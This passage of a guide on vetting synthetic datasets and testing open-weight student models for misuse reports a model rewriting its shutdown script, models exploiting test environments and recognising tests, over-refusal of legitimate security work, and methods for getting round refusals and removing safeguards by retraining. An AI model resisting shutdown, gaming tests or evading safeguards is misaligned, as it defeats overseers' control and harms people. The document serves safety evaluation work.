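To illustrate the effect of such errors with invented figures, suppose that 104 of the 52,000 items in a dataset the size of Alpaca's are harmful. Suppose also that a classifier finds 90% of the harmful items (90% recall) and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

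- Harmful items caught: 0.90 × 104 ≈ 94
- Harmful items missed: 104 − 94 = 10
- Harmless items flagged: 0.01 × 51,896 ≈ 519

Only about 15% of the 613 flagged items are harmful, but there are few enough for people to read them all. The ten harmful items that remain are the ones that were hardest for the classifier to detect.

A 1% false-alarm rate may be optimistic. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5-mini's labels with human labels on 900 machine-written texts. The model flagged 92% of the hate speech, and 79% of its alarms were correct. The paper's error counts imply that it wrongly flagged about 9% of the other texts. At the same rates, the imaginary dataset in the illustration would produce about 4,600 false alarms, and only about 2% of alarms would be correct. The share of correct alarms falls from 79% to 2% because hate speech made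 up about a quarter of the paper's sample, while only 0.2% of the imaginary dataset is harmful. The paper's harmless texts were also harder to judge than, say, algebra problems, so a real dataset might produce fewer false alarms.

Deleting everything a classifier flags can also remove harmless texts. In the same study, Google's Perspective classifier correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508, some of them affectionate. Becker and colleagues attribute the errors to the threshold they chose, and a developer would also have to choose one.

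### Human readers

People should read every flagged item and a random sample of the rest. As another illustration, suppose that they read 3,000 random items out of 52,000 and find nothing harmful. If a share p of the dataset is harmful, the probability of this result is about (1 − p)^3,000. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes the probability 5%:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

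About 52 harmful items may therefore remain. If a reviewer read only 200 items, the number that one of Self-Instruct's developers checked for errors, and found no harmful items, the limit would be 1.5%, or 780 items. To rule out five or more harmful items with the same confidence, a reviewer would have to read about 45% of the dataset.

The limit of 52 is correct only if readers recognise every harmful item. If they notice only four in five, it rises to about 65. Readers also disagree about what is harmful. Hartvigsen and colleagues had three people rate each of 792 statements as toxic, ambiguous or harmless. All three agreed on only 55% of the statements, though at least two agreed on 93%.

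The harm from a few dozen missed items depends on what they contain. Fifty crude jokes would embarrass the publisher, but one working procedure for making a dangerous chemical could do much more harm. Random sampling is too weak a check for such material, so the developer should search the dataset for the relevant subjects and have a specialist read everything found.

### Harm that no single item contains

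Both calculations count harmful items, so neither can detect a harmful dataset made up of harmless items. Harmless examples can weaken a student model's refusals, improve its performance on related dangerous tasks or pass on a hidden trait. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) reports that OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged nothing in most of the datasets researchers built to make models harmful. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge in practice from filtered data.

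A developer can look for such effects by training a small model on the dataset. They should compare the result with both the original model and a copy trained on a similar amount of ordinary text. Brach and colleagues fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on the Moltbook posts, and its score on a test of truthfulness fell from 36.6% to 18.7% at the strongest training setting. When they trained the same model on an equal amount of Reddit text, its score fell to 21.4%, so most of the drop apparently had little to do with AI authorship.

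Another model also rated how well each version's answers agreed with human values. At the middle training setting, the Moltbook version scored 80 out of 100 and the Reddit version 75. Each score had a margin of error of at least 15 points, so the test could detect only a large effect.

A small model may also be unable to learn what a larger one would. *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025) found that the effect of mixing several sources of synthetic data depended on the student model's size, and that some combinations produced fluent, high-risk output. PleIAs's training text included symbols for certainty and doubt. These symbols helped predict which answers were accurate in the models with more than 300 million parameters, but not in the 56-million-parameter model. Developers therefore have reason to test at least two sizes, including the largest they can afford, though a good result still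 leaves some doubt about larger models.

### Datasets that contain harmful text on purpose

Some researchers publish harmful text because others need it to build defences. Hartvigsen and colleagues created an early example, ToxiGen, by generating 274,186 statements about 13 groups, split almost equally between toxic and harmless. Hate-speech detectors had learned to associate any mention of a minority with abuse, so they flagged harmless statements and missed hateful ones that were worded politely. Training detectors on ToxiGen improved them by 7% to 19% on three collections of human-written text.

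ToxiGen was released with its data and code open to the public. The paper acknowledges that people could use its methods to spread machine-written hate speech, but argues that "ignoring this possibility does not make it go away". This is a good reason to study the problem openly, but it doesn't show that every part of the work had to be available to everyone.

Later researchers have often been more restrictive. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) contains 7,838 texts from six language models, which people labelled as hate speech or not. The researchers review each request for access by hand. The F1 score of Perspective, a hate speech detector, fell from 0.878 on GPT-3.5's text to 0.621 on GPT-4's, so a detector that works on one model's output can do much worse on a newer model's. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) offers its machine-written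 hate speech on request to people who declare how they intend to use it. For *DANGERLENS* (2026), a study of how models represent dangerous subjects, the researchers keep the full harmful answers under controlled access and publish overall results with short excerpts.

The survey *Guardians and Offenders* (2025) points out that machine-written examples also reduce the need to collect real abuse. It mentions KoTox, a Korean collection of 39,000 toxic instructions and outputs for teaching models to reject such requests.

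Datasets for safety training and testing are often easier to obtain. *How I Aligned Your Model* releases all its harmful prompts, including versions written to get around refusals, to anyone who accepts a content warning and terms of use. Each comes with a safe refusal. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) has 987 harmful questions that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from Wikipedia material. Each public row includes the question and a summary of the unsafe answer. The researchers left out several categories they considered unsuitable for a public test, such as identifying private people.

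This difference in access is partly justified. A harmful question is of little use to a criminal without an answer, and an answer based on Wikipedia adds little to what is already public. Hate speech can be posted as it is, but withholding it only slightly hinders someone who can run an open model. In Becker and colleagues' tests, a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model produced hate speech in 1,253 of 1,836 responses. Detailed answers to dangerous technical questions deserve the strictest control because they are usable and harder to obtain elsewhere.

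### Publishing only part of a dataset

A developer who doesn't want to release everything can still publish a sample, the prompts or the code that generated the data.

| What is published | What other people can do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| All the data | Check it fully and train on it immediately | Misuse takes no further work |
| A sample | Judge its format and quality | They cannot repeat training at full size |
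| The prompts only | Collect new answers from any teacher | The answers will differ, and may be more harmful |
| The generating code | Make more data, including on new subjects | It restrains only people without money or skill |

The protection offered by the last two options depends on the teacher. Becker and colleagues reran HateBench's prompts on the models it had used. GPT-3.5 produced 455 hateful texts, down from 1,079, and GPT-4 produced none, down from 312, because prompts that had once got around their refusals no longer worked. Nobody could have recreated that part of the dataset from the prompts. The open-weight models had not changed, and they produced more hate speech than before. Vicuna's total rose from 703 to 874, although part of the increase may come from the labelling, because people labelled the original dataset and GPT-5-mini labelled the new one. Withholding an open-weight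 teacher's answers therefore protects very little if the prompts are public.

Cost can also be a barrier for people who have only the code or a description of the method, as it was with Persona Hub. PleIAs used about 6,100 GPU hours to produce its final corpus and made 81,264 requests to Gemini 2.5 Pro to train its helper models. But code can be riskier than the data. For example, someone with ToxiGen's code could adapt its method to target groups beyond the 13 in its dataset.

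If a sample of 3,000 items is enough to show what a dataset is like, the developer can have people read every item before publication instead of estimating how many bad ones remain. The sample should still be random, or at least come with an explanation of what the developer removed, because outsiders can learn little about the rest of the dataset from a hand-picked selection.

Leaving out material that seems useless can make research harder to check. Shen and colleagues left out the responses they had labelled as refusals. When Becker and colleagues got far fewer refusals from some of the open-weight models, they could not work out why.

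## Testing the finished model for misuse

Screening a dataset can't show how a model trained on it will behave, so the developer also has to test the finished model. People who download the model can change it, so tests of the published version cover only part of what a release makes possible.

Most model cards give little evidence of testing for misuse. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. About three-quarters had fields about safety, but these often held only a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, without describing how the model was tested, how it failed or which conditions made failure more likely.

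### Choosing which misuses to test

No team can test everything, so it makes sense to start with what the teacher was good at and what the training data covered.

| What the student learned | Plausible misuse | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Programming and command-line work | Breaking into computer systems | Success at practice hacking challenges |
| Biology or chemistry | Help with dangerous laboratory work | Skill at finding errors in ordinary procedures |
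| Fluent conversation | Fraud, propaganda, abuse | Whether readers find the text convincing |
| Medical advice | Forged prescriptions, self-harm | Whether clinicians consider the answers usable |
| Mathematics | Few direct misuses | Refusals, plus a quick check of other subjects |

The quick check matters because a student model can improve on subjects that are absent from its dataset. If the teacher model was a frontier model, the developer should test the student's knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, even if the dataset contained only algebra.

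Each misuse needs a specific description. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests stating which bottleneck the model removes, how this changes the speed, scale or expertise involved, what human work and physical constraints remain, and whether the same ability also helps defenders. For example, a fluent student model could save a criminal the work of writing ten thousand personalised fraudulent emails, but the criminal would still need addresses and a way to collect the money. A bank could use the same model to recognise the emails.

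The team should also decide what counts as a violation before it sees any answers. This is hardest in cybersecurity, where the same tool can protect a network or break into it. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) points out that most people who ask a model for security help are defenders, so a model that refuses a legitimate request has also failed. The test set should therefore include harmless requests that resemble the harmful ones. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures how well a model balances refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. One of its five component tests checks whether common workarounds get past the model's refusals.

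### Testing the model as people will download it

The first tests should use the exact files, chat format and default system prompt that the developer will publish, because the earlier experiments on refusals and hidden preferences showed that format and prompts can change the results a great deal.

The developer should give the base model the same requests. If the student complies more often, the fine-tuning probably weakened its refusals. A base model trained only to continue text is a poor comparison because it may not answer requests at all. In that case, the developer can also test the chat version published by the same company.

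Testing the teacher as well as the student shows how much of the teacher's ability the student acquired. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* reports this as the share of the gap between the student before fine-tuning and the teacher that fine-tuning closed. A proprietary teacher's terms may not allow harmful test requests, and its owner's filters may block some of them. If they do, the result measures the whole service and not the model alone. Developers can test an open-weight teacher on their own computers.

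A comparison is fair only if each model is tested under conditions that allow its best performance. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares a programming model with 32 billion parameters to other models. Meta ran each comparison model with its developer's recommended settings and allowed all of them up to 65,536 tokens of output. It tried several system prompts in each subject and reported the best result. It also ran ordinary benchmarks on the comparison models to check that its test setup had not weakened them.

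### Willing models and useful ones

Compliance and usefulness need separate scores, because a model may agree to a harmful request and then produce something worthless. An early test of small open models shows the difference. Giannaccini and Kleineidam ran the test, reported in *Open to misuse?*, for Democracy Reporting International, an organisation that tracks disinformation. They took the position of a potential abuser and tested the seven-billion-parameter versions of Dolly 2.0, Zephyr and Falcon, paying only for a subscription to Google's Colab computing service.

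Some of the prompts asked directly for racist or conspiratorial text. Others tried to get around possible safeguards by giving the model a narrator's role, setting an artistic context or asking a leading question. Neutral prompts, such as a request for a tweet about the benefits of vaccines, served as a control for style.

Dolly and Zephyr both reliably produced what the direct prompts asked for. Dolly's language was poor, and its tweets were often far too short or too long to use. Zephyr wrote well-structured tweets with fitting hashtags, but was less coherent when defending a whole theory. It once attached a warning to its answer, but this happened too rarely to count as a safeguard.

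Zephyr was the only one of these two models trained on synthetic data. Hugging Face made it from Mistral 7B by distillation, while Databricks employees wrote Dolly's fine-tuning examples by hand. Dolly's results show that a model can comply with harmful requests without being trained on another model's outputs. Zephyr's better writing may be partly due to distillation, but its base model was also newer and more capable than Dolly's, so the test can't separate the two causes.

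Falcon repeated the prompts and gave confused or evasive answers. Giannaccini and Kleineidam describe some of these answers as defensive, but a model that repeats the question may just be bad at following instructions. A team that counted such answers as refusals would mistake this inability for safety, and the mistake would become obvious as soon as someone fine-tuned the model to follow instructions better.

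Refusals can also hide a model's ability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its cybersecurity benchmark. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive cybersecurity or dual-use biology tasks. A single combined score would have made Claude look weak, even though SaferAI had learned nothing about its ability.

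A newer benchmark, described in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism, measures a model's disposition to help a terrorist separately from the practical advantage its help would give. Oathout and colleagues similarly score the user's request and the model's response separately. In their test of 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse, the best open-weight model broke the rules in 44% of cases, while every closed frontier model did so in fewer than 16%. They advise testing models as coding agents that write and run programs, then asking security experts whether the result is dangerous, since code that looks malicious may not work.

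### Checking the automatic judge

People can't read every answer from several models, so developers usually have another model judge them. These judges can make the same kinds of errors as the classifiers that screen datasets, and they also have trouble with answers that only partly help. Meta noticed that gpt-oss-120b sometimes responded to a hacking challenge with general strategies without carrying them out. A judge could reasonably classify this as either compliance or refusal, and a test of ability would record only a failure.

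Even modest error rates can hide a large change. Suppose that a judge recognises 90% of the answers that comply with a harmful request and wrongly flags 10% of those that refuse. If the base model really complies 5% of the time and the student 25%, the judge would report these rates:

- Base model: 0.90 × 5% + 0.10 × 95% = 14%
- Student: 0.90 × 25% + 0.10 × 75% = 30%

Compliance has increased fivefold, but the judge reports that it has roughly doubled.

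To correct this, two people can label a random sample of 100 answers that the judge flagged and 100 that it did not, without seeing the judge's verdict or the model's name. They should discuss any disagreements. The corrected rate is then

(share flagged × share of flagged answers that comply) + (share not flagged × share of unflagged answers that comply).

In the example, people would find that about 75% of the student's flagged answers and 3.6% of its unflagged answers actually complied. The estimated compliance rate is therefore 0.30 × 75% + 0.70 × 3.6%, or about 25%. The developer should repeat the check for each model, because a judge that correctly classifies the base model's short refusals may misclassify a student's refusals that follow long reasoning.

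Neither the judge nor an ordinary reader can tell whether a plausible laboratory procedure would work, so someone trained in the subject has to score usefulness, at least for the answers that look most serious.

### Measuring what refusals hide

All of these tests cover only the unmodified model. *TamperBench* (2026), a collection of tests for modified models, warns that testing only the original version may make its safeguards look stronger than they are.

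Meta left out tests in which someone retrains the model for harm because it assumed that a malicious user would not be an expert in language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* partly supports this assumption, saying that many users won't have the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards. But one skilled person can publish a modified copy for everyone else. The terrorism benchmark in CTC Sentinel included copies of open-weight models that other people had already modified to stop them refusing requests, and it found almost no safeguards left in them. Meta says it intends to add retraining to future evaluations.

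Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, offer free software for measuring how much a model's safeguards hold back. They first combine what the model knows with how often it complies:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is the difference that the safeguards make:

safety gap = capability with safeguards removed − capability as published

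The researchers measure accuracy with a public set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The questions test knowledge that a weapon-maker or hacker would need, but most are harmless in themselves, so models rarely refuse them. To measure compliance, the researchers use 1,111 openly harmful questions, which they generated with a student of DeepSeek R1 and published without answers. An automatic judge decides whether each response complies.

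The researchers tested five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. As published, most complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful biology questions. After the researchers removed the safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95%. Accuracy hardly changed, so Meta's safety training had mostly affected whether the models answered and had little effect on their knowledge.

Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% in the smallest model to about 85% in the largest. If removing safeguards raised compliance from 5% to 95% in both models, the safety gap would be 0.55 × 0.90 ≈ 0.50 for the smallest and 0.85 × 0.90 ≈ 0.77 for the largest. The measured gap also widened with size for both Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Most of the published models scored below 0.05 at every size, so a developer who tested only those versions would have seen almost no difference between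 a small model and a model hundreds of times larger.

The formula understates this difference because it ignores guessing. A model that guesses at random still gets about a quarter of four-choice questions right, so its effective dangerous capability would be 0.25 if it always complied. After a standard correction for guessing, 55% accuracy corresponds to answering about 40% of the questions without guessing, and 85% to about 80%. The largest model can therefore answer about twice as many questions without guessing as the smallest.

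One method of removing safeguards, which involved retraining, lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though larger models lost less. Another method left quality almost unchanged, so developers can't assume that removing safeguards will make a model noticeably worse.

Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is imperfect, since a model may be worse at open-ended dangerous tasks than at harmless multiple-choice questions. A small gap can also be falsely reassuring. GLM-5.2 refused nothing in SaferAI's tests, so on those tasks there were no refusals to remove and its gap would be close to zero. Developers should report both capability figures along with the difference.

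### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Removing refusals shows what a model already knows, but an attacker could also train the model to cause harm more effectively. OpenAI tested for this before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning system to train the model as that attacker might.

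An extra round of training brought gpt-oss's refusals close to zero without lowering its scores on ordinary benchmarks. To increase its biological ability, the researchers trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions. They also had OpenAI's o3 model insert mistakes into laboratory procedures for gpt-oss to find, because gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at this task.

They compared the result with a version of o3 that does not refuse and with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

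| Biology test | What it covers | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Retrained gpt-oss against open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical knowledge that papers rarely explain | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Errors in published procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
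| TroubleshootingBench | Errors in unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

The Gryphon test shows why the published version is a poor guide to what the model can do after retraining. The published version scored zero because it refused to answer, but the retrained model passed the approximate expert score of 20%. On ProtocolQA, the model stayed below the experts even after training aimed at the skill being tested.

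The biosecurity non-profit SecureBio helped run four further tests. On average, the retrained model did about as well on them as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. The claim that gpt-oss was weaker than o3 therefore holds for most of OpenAI's own biology tests but not for these four.

Retraining made little difference to the model's performance in cybersecurity. The researchers tested it on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text. Scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and remained below o3's. In larger simulated networks, every model failed every task unless the researchers gave it hints.

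The original model had never refused these challenges, so removing refusals couldn't help. Browsing hardly helped either, because the retrained model didn't try to use the browser in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up too early, and more practice at hacking did not fix these problems.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what open models already offered, without substantially advancing it. They probably overestimated the addition, because they retrained gpt-oss but not the other open models, and gave those models no browser in OpenAI's own tests. Treating every model the same way would make the comparison cleaner. The researchers say they lacked the capacity to do this, but it would be much easier when comparing a small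 student with its base model.

### How the results affected the release

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company asked whether attackers could train the model to reach "High" capability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help to create a known biological threat. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High. The company also judged a significant advance unlikely, and published the weights. Wallace and colleagues say their results contributed to the decision to publish, along with other evidence.

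Outsiders had a limited part in the process. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an early draft of the method and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI said it adopted nine, but METR listed only eight as implemented. One of these was to report refusals before and after retraining, so that readers could tell whether a model failed because it refused or because it lacked the ability. Another led OpenAI to correct an early version of ProtocolQA that had made models look better than they were.

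OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether to release the model. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says it removed one reference at OpenAI's request but didn't change its conclusions.

The most serious gap in OpenAI's unusually thorough study was that it didn't include the scores that would count as High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it didn't share them or explain its reasoning. Readers can therefore check how gpt-oss compared with o3, but not how close either model was to the threshold that would have changed the decision.

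### Tests of later open models

Later evaluations cover much stronger models. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published a preliminary assessment of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). One of the tests was ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can build a complete working attack from a given software flaw. Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models that the study did not name. Kimi K3 was well behind the best proprietary models, but the comparison doesn't show how much it added to what open models could already do.

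Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers more kinds of harm. DeepSeek commissioned the study but could not change its findings, and the two companies agreed on the fee in advance. Concordia tested the model with and without additional guardrails and compared it with its predecessor, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Concordia found that DeepSeek V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open and proprietary models in all five areas it tested. It stressed, however, that lower capability doesn't necessarily mean lower risk once a model is in use. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws but couldn't complete an attack on a live target by itself. It beat human scores on some biology benchmarks and could help with laboratory troubleshooting. It was much safer than its predecessor, but clearly more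 willing than the other models to attempt persuasion on harmful topics.

The results depended heavily on the guardrails. When testers adapted their prompts to get around the model's refusals, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance to these attacks by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In one test of whether the model would let people shut it down, it rewrote the shutdown script in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. The figures without guardrails are the relevant ones for an open release, because people who download the weights can run the model without guardrails.

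Even those figures don't represent the worst case, because Concordia sent requests to the model through an API and did not alter its weights. It did not test what someone could achieve by retraining DeepSeek V4 Pro, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

### What the tests can miss

A low score may mean that the testers didn't get the best out of the model. One cause is too few attempts. If a model solves a hacking challenge 5% of the time and each attempt is independent, its chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts is

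1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

The chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is above 99%. Meta counts a cybersecurity challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds, because real attackers can try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker searching public code for flaws on a private computer could make that many attempts, but hundreds of failures on a live system would probably attract attention.

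Tools and search can matter as much as training. Most of the biological improvement in gpt-oss came from removing refusals and adding the browser, so a test without internet access would have missed much of it. Both OpenAI and Meta gave their models fairly basic tools. Other researchers have improved results by having one agent keep track of a long task and pass parts of it to other agents, and anyone can later build such a system around a published model. The amount of text a model is allowed to write also affects the result, as it did for OpenAI's two student models, one trained on summaries and the other on full traces.

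Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Concordia AI found frequent signs of this on some well-known benchmarks, including its shutdown test, and advises caution about those results. Developers can read the logs for comments about being tested, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Some errors make a model look more dangerous than it is. Concordia saw DeepSeek V4 Pro search for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment. OpenAI blocked websites that contained solutions to its hacking challenges so that models couldn't look them up. A good score on a practice challenge is also weak evidence that a model could attack a defended company network, where staff and security software respond.

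Later training is the hardest problem because it hasn't happened when the model is tested. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) tested six methods meant to stop people from retraining a model for harm. The researchers ran the same attack on four protected models at three different training rates and measured the results repeatedly as training continued. Every defence weakened, so a model that passes a short retraining test may fail a longer one.

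Training for a good purpose can have the same effect. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that extensively retrains an open model and then publishes the result, a case OpenAI's study did not cover. Future teacher models will also be better than today's, and anyone could use their outputs to improve a student model that is already public. A developer's tests therefore measure the risk under the methods available at the time, and they become less reassuring as those methods improve.

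### A minimum set of tests

A small academic team with a student of a few billion parameters can cover the most important points in a few weeks.

1. List three to five misuses based on the teacher's strengths, and write down what would count as a violation.
2. Give the student and its base model about 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that resemble them, using the settings planned for release. If a model complies with 10% of 200 harmful requests, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way.
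3. Have people check the automatic judge, and ask someone who knows the subject to score how useful the most worrying answers are.
4. Compare the student and the base model on public multiple-choice tests of hazardous knowledge.
5. Assume that someone will remove all the refusals.

The team can complete the last step without producing an unsafe model. Removing safeguards hardly affected accuracy in the Llama experiments, so the team can assume a compliance rate of 100% for both models and compare their accuracy. If the student is no more accurate than its base model, its fine-tuning has probably added little to what people could already get by modifying the base. If it is clearly more accurate on questions about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, the team should delay publication and consult a specialist.

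A large laboratory should do all of this and also retrain the model for harmful tasks, because its models are more capable and it has the staff and computers to imitate a serious attacker. The retrained model needs web search, good tools and many attempts at each task. The laboratory should give the strongest existing open models the same training and tools, at least in the subject of most concern, and keep every modified copy private. Its staff should read the logs for hidden refusals, cheating and signs that the model recognised the test.

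Before it runs the tests, the laboratory should also publish which results would stop a release. Outside reviewers need enough time to request new experiments and the freedom to publish their conclusions without the company's approval.

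## Weighing the added risk against what is already available

A student model that answers half the questions on a test of dangerous biology may add a lot of risk or almost none, depending on what people can already get elsewhere. Alpaca's developers used this idea of marginal risk when they argued that there was little left to protect because the recipe was public and cheap, and OpenAI used it when it compared gpt-oss with other open models. The result depends heavily on which alternatives a developer compares the model with.

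### Six steps for judging a release

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, divide the judgement into six steps, based on the way computer security specialists analyse threats. A developer can apply them to a student model like this:

1. Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, and who that person is. For a student that learned fluent writing, "a small criminal group sends personalised emails posing as a bank" is specific enough to assess, but "cybercrime" isn't.
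2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. Criminals sent fraudulent emails long before language models existed, so the total losses from such emails don't measure what the student would add.
3. List the existing defences. Email filters, for example, can catch fraudulent messages whether a person or a model wrote them.
4. Look for evidence of added risk. Here the developer sets the student's test results beside those of the models and tools that people would otherwise use.
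5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to anything new. They may be able to adapt a filter quickly, and examples of the student's writing could help to train it.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. For a student model, these include any unknown teachers and the chance that someone will later train it on a better teacher's answers.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They argued that such studies could not show by themselves that open models had increased the risk to society, but they didn't call the studies wrong.

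They also concluded that open image models added considerable risk of sexual images made without the subject's consent. People could fine-tune these models to depict a specific person, non-experts found them much easier to use than Photoshop, and some of the models could run on a phone. They judged the added risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the models too.

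In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to find software flaws, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the leading tools. The open-weight Kimi K3 has since had some success at building attacks in a government test, so anyone releasing a student model trained for programming now has to repeat the analysis with current models.

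The six steps don't produce a decision. Kapoor and colleagues point out that their framework has no way to weigh benefits against added risk and covers only the kinds of misuse people have already thought of.

### Four possible comparisons

Developers have to choose a baseline when they look for evidence of added risk, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they choose inconsistently. There are four obvious baselines for a student model.

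Comparing the student with its base model shows what the fine-tuning contributed. A small team can do this with little extra work, since it already has both models. But if a stronger model is free to download, someone planning harm can use that instead, so a large gain over a weak base may not help them.

Comparing the student model with the best open model shows whether the release extends what anyone can run without supervision. The comparison has to use a model that the person in question could run. If the best open model needs a rack of data-centre processors and the student runs on a laptop, the developer should also compare the student with the best open model that fits on a laptop.

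A student model can add risk even though it is usually less capable than its teacher, because people can reach a proprietary teacher only through its owner's safeguards, and nothing similar protects a downloaded student. The size of the added risk depends on how well those safeguards work, which Kapoor and colleagues warn against taking for granted. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave people without biological training access to leading models, and 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

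The baseline for measuring the total risk that AI adds is what people can do with search engines and textbooks. Researchers can't test a search engine on its own, so they have to recruit people and compare those who have a model with those who don't. These studies are expensive, and they measure the combined effect of all the models the participants used, which may be far larger than the effect of releasing one more.

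*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests that when judging a particular release, it could be valuable to compare the new model with other available models instead of with the web. It also warns that this baseline could let the total risk grow exponentially.

### Two hypothetical releases

In this invented example, several models take the same test of dangerous ability with their safeguards removed. The base model answers 20% of the questions correctly, the best open model 45% and the teacher 70%. One developer wants to publish a student that scores 24%, and another wants to publish one that scores 52%.

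The table also includes the teacher with the safeguards that public users would face. If these block 90% of harmful requests, someone who asks each question once will get correct answers to 70% × 10% = 7% of them. Someone who rewords the questions and keeps trying would get more.

| Compared with | Baseline score | Student scoring 24 | Student scoring 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | +4 | +32 |
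| Best open model | 45 | −21 | +7 |
| Teacher, safeguards removed | 70 | −46 | −18 |
| Teacher, safeguards in place | 7 | +17 | +45 |

The student that scored 24 improved on its base model by four points, but anyone who wanted this kind of help could already download the model that scores 45. Unless the student is much easier to find or run, its score on this test is no reason to withhold it.

The student scoring 52 would lead all other open models on this test by seven points. The developer should first check whether that lead could be due to chance. With 200 questions, it could be, because the margin of error on the difference is about ten points either way if the two results are independent. With 1,000 questions, the margin is about four points.

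If the lead holds up, the decision to publish depends on the kind of misuse. Suppose the test measures how convincingly a model writes fraudulent emails. A model that scores 45 may already write well enough for fraud, and a criminal still has to get the emails past filters and collect the money. Publishing the student model would then be reasonable if it were useful for other things.

Now suppose the test measures skill at troubleshooting work with dangerous viruses, and specialists score 50. The student scores higher than the specialists, which no open model had done before, and the extra questions it answers may cover the problems that usually stop people. Defences such as new vaccines take much longer to prepare than an email filter. The developer should hold the model back until specialists have examined it, even though the lead is the same seven points.

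The damage a release could do also depends on the size of the existing harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating added risk in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. A release that makes a very common fraud slightly more successful could therefore do more damage than one that doubles a rare and minor offence.

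Some proposals would give the stronger student too little scrutiny. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) bases scrutiny on how capable a release is compared with the best closed models, and recommends only simplified evaluation and self-governance for releases well below them. The student might qualify for this lighter treatment because it is 18 points behind its teacher, even though it would be the strongest model that anyone could run without safeguards.

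Because a dataset can't be scored directly, its developer can train two copies of the same base model, one on the new dataset and one on the best public dataset on the same subject, and compare them in the same way.

### When each release raises the baseline

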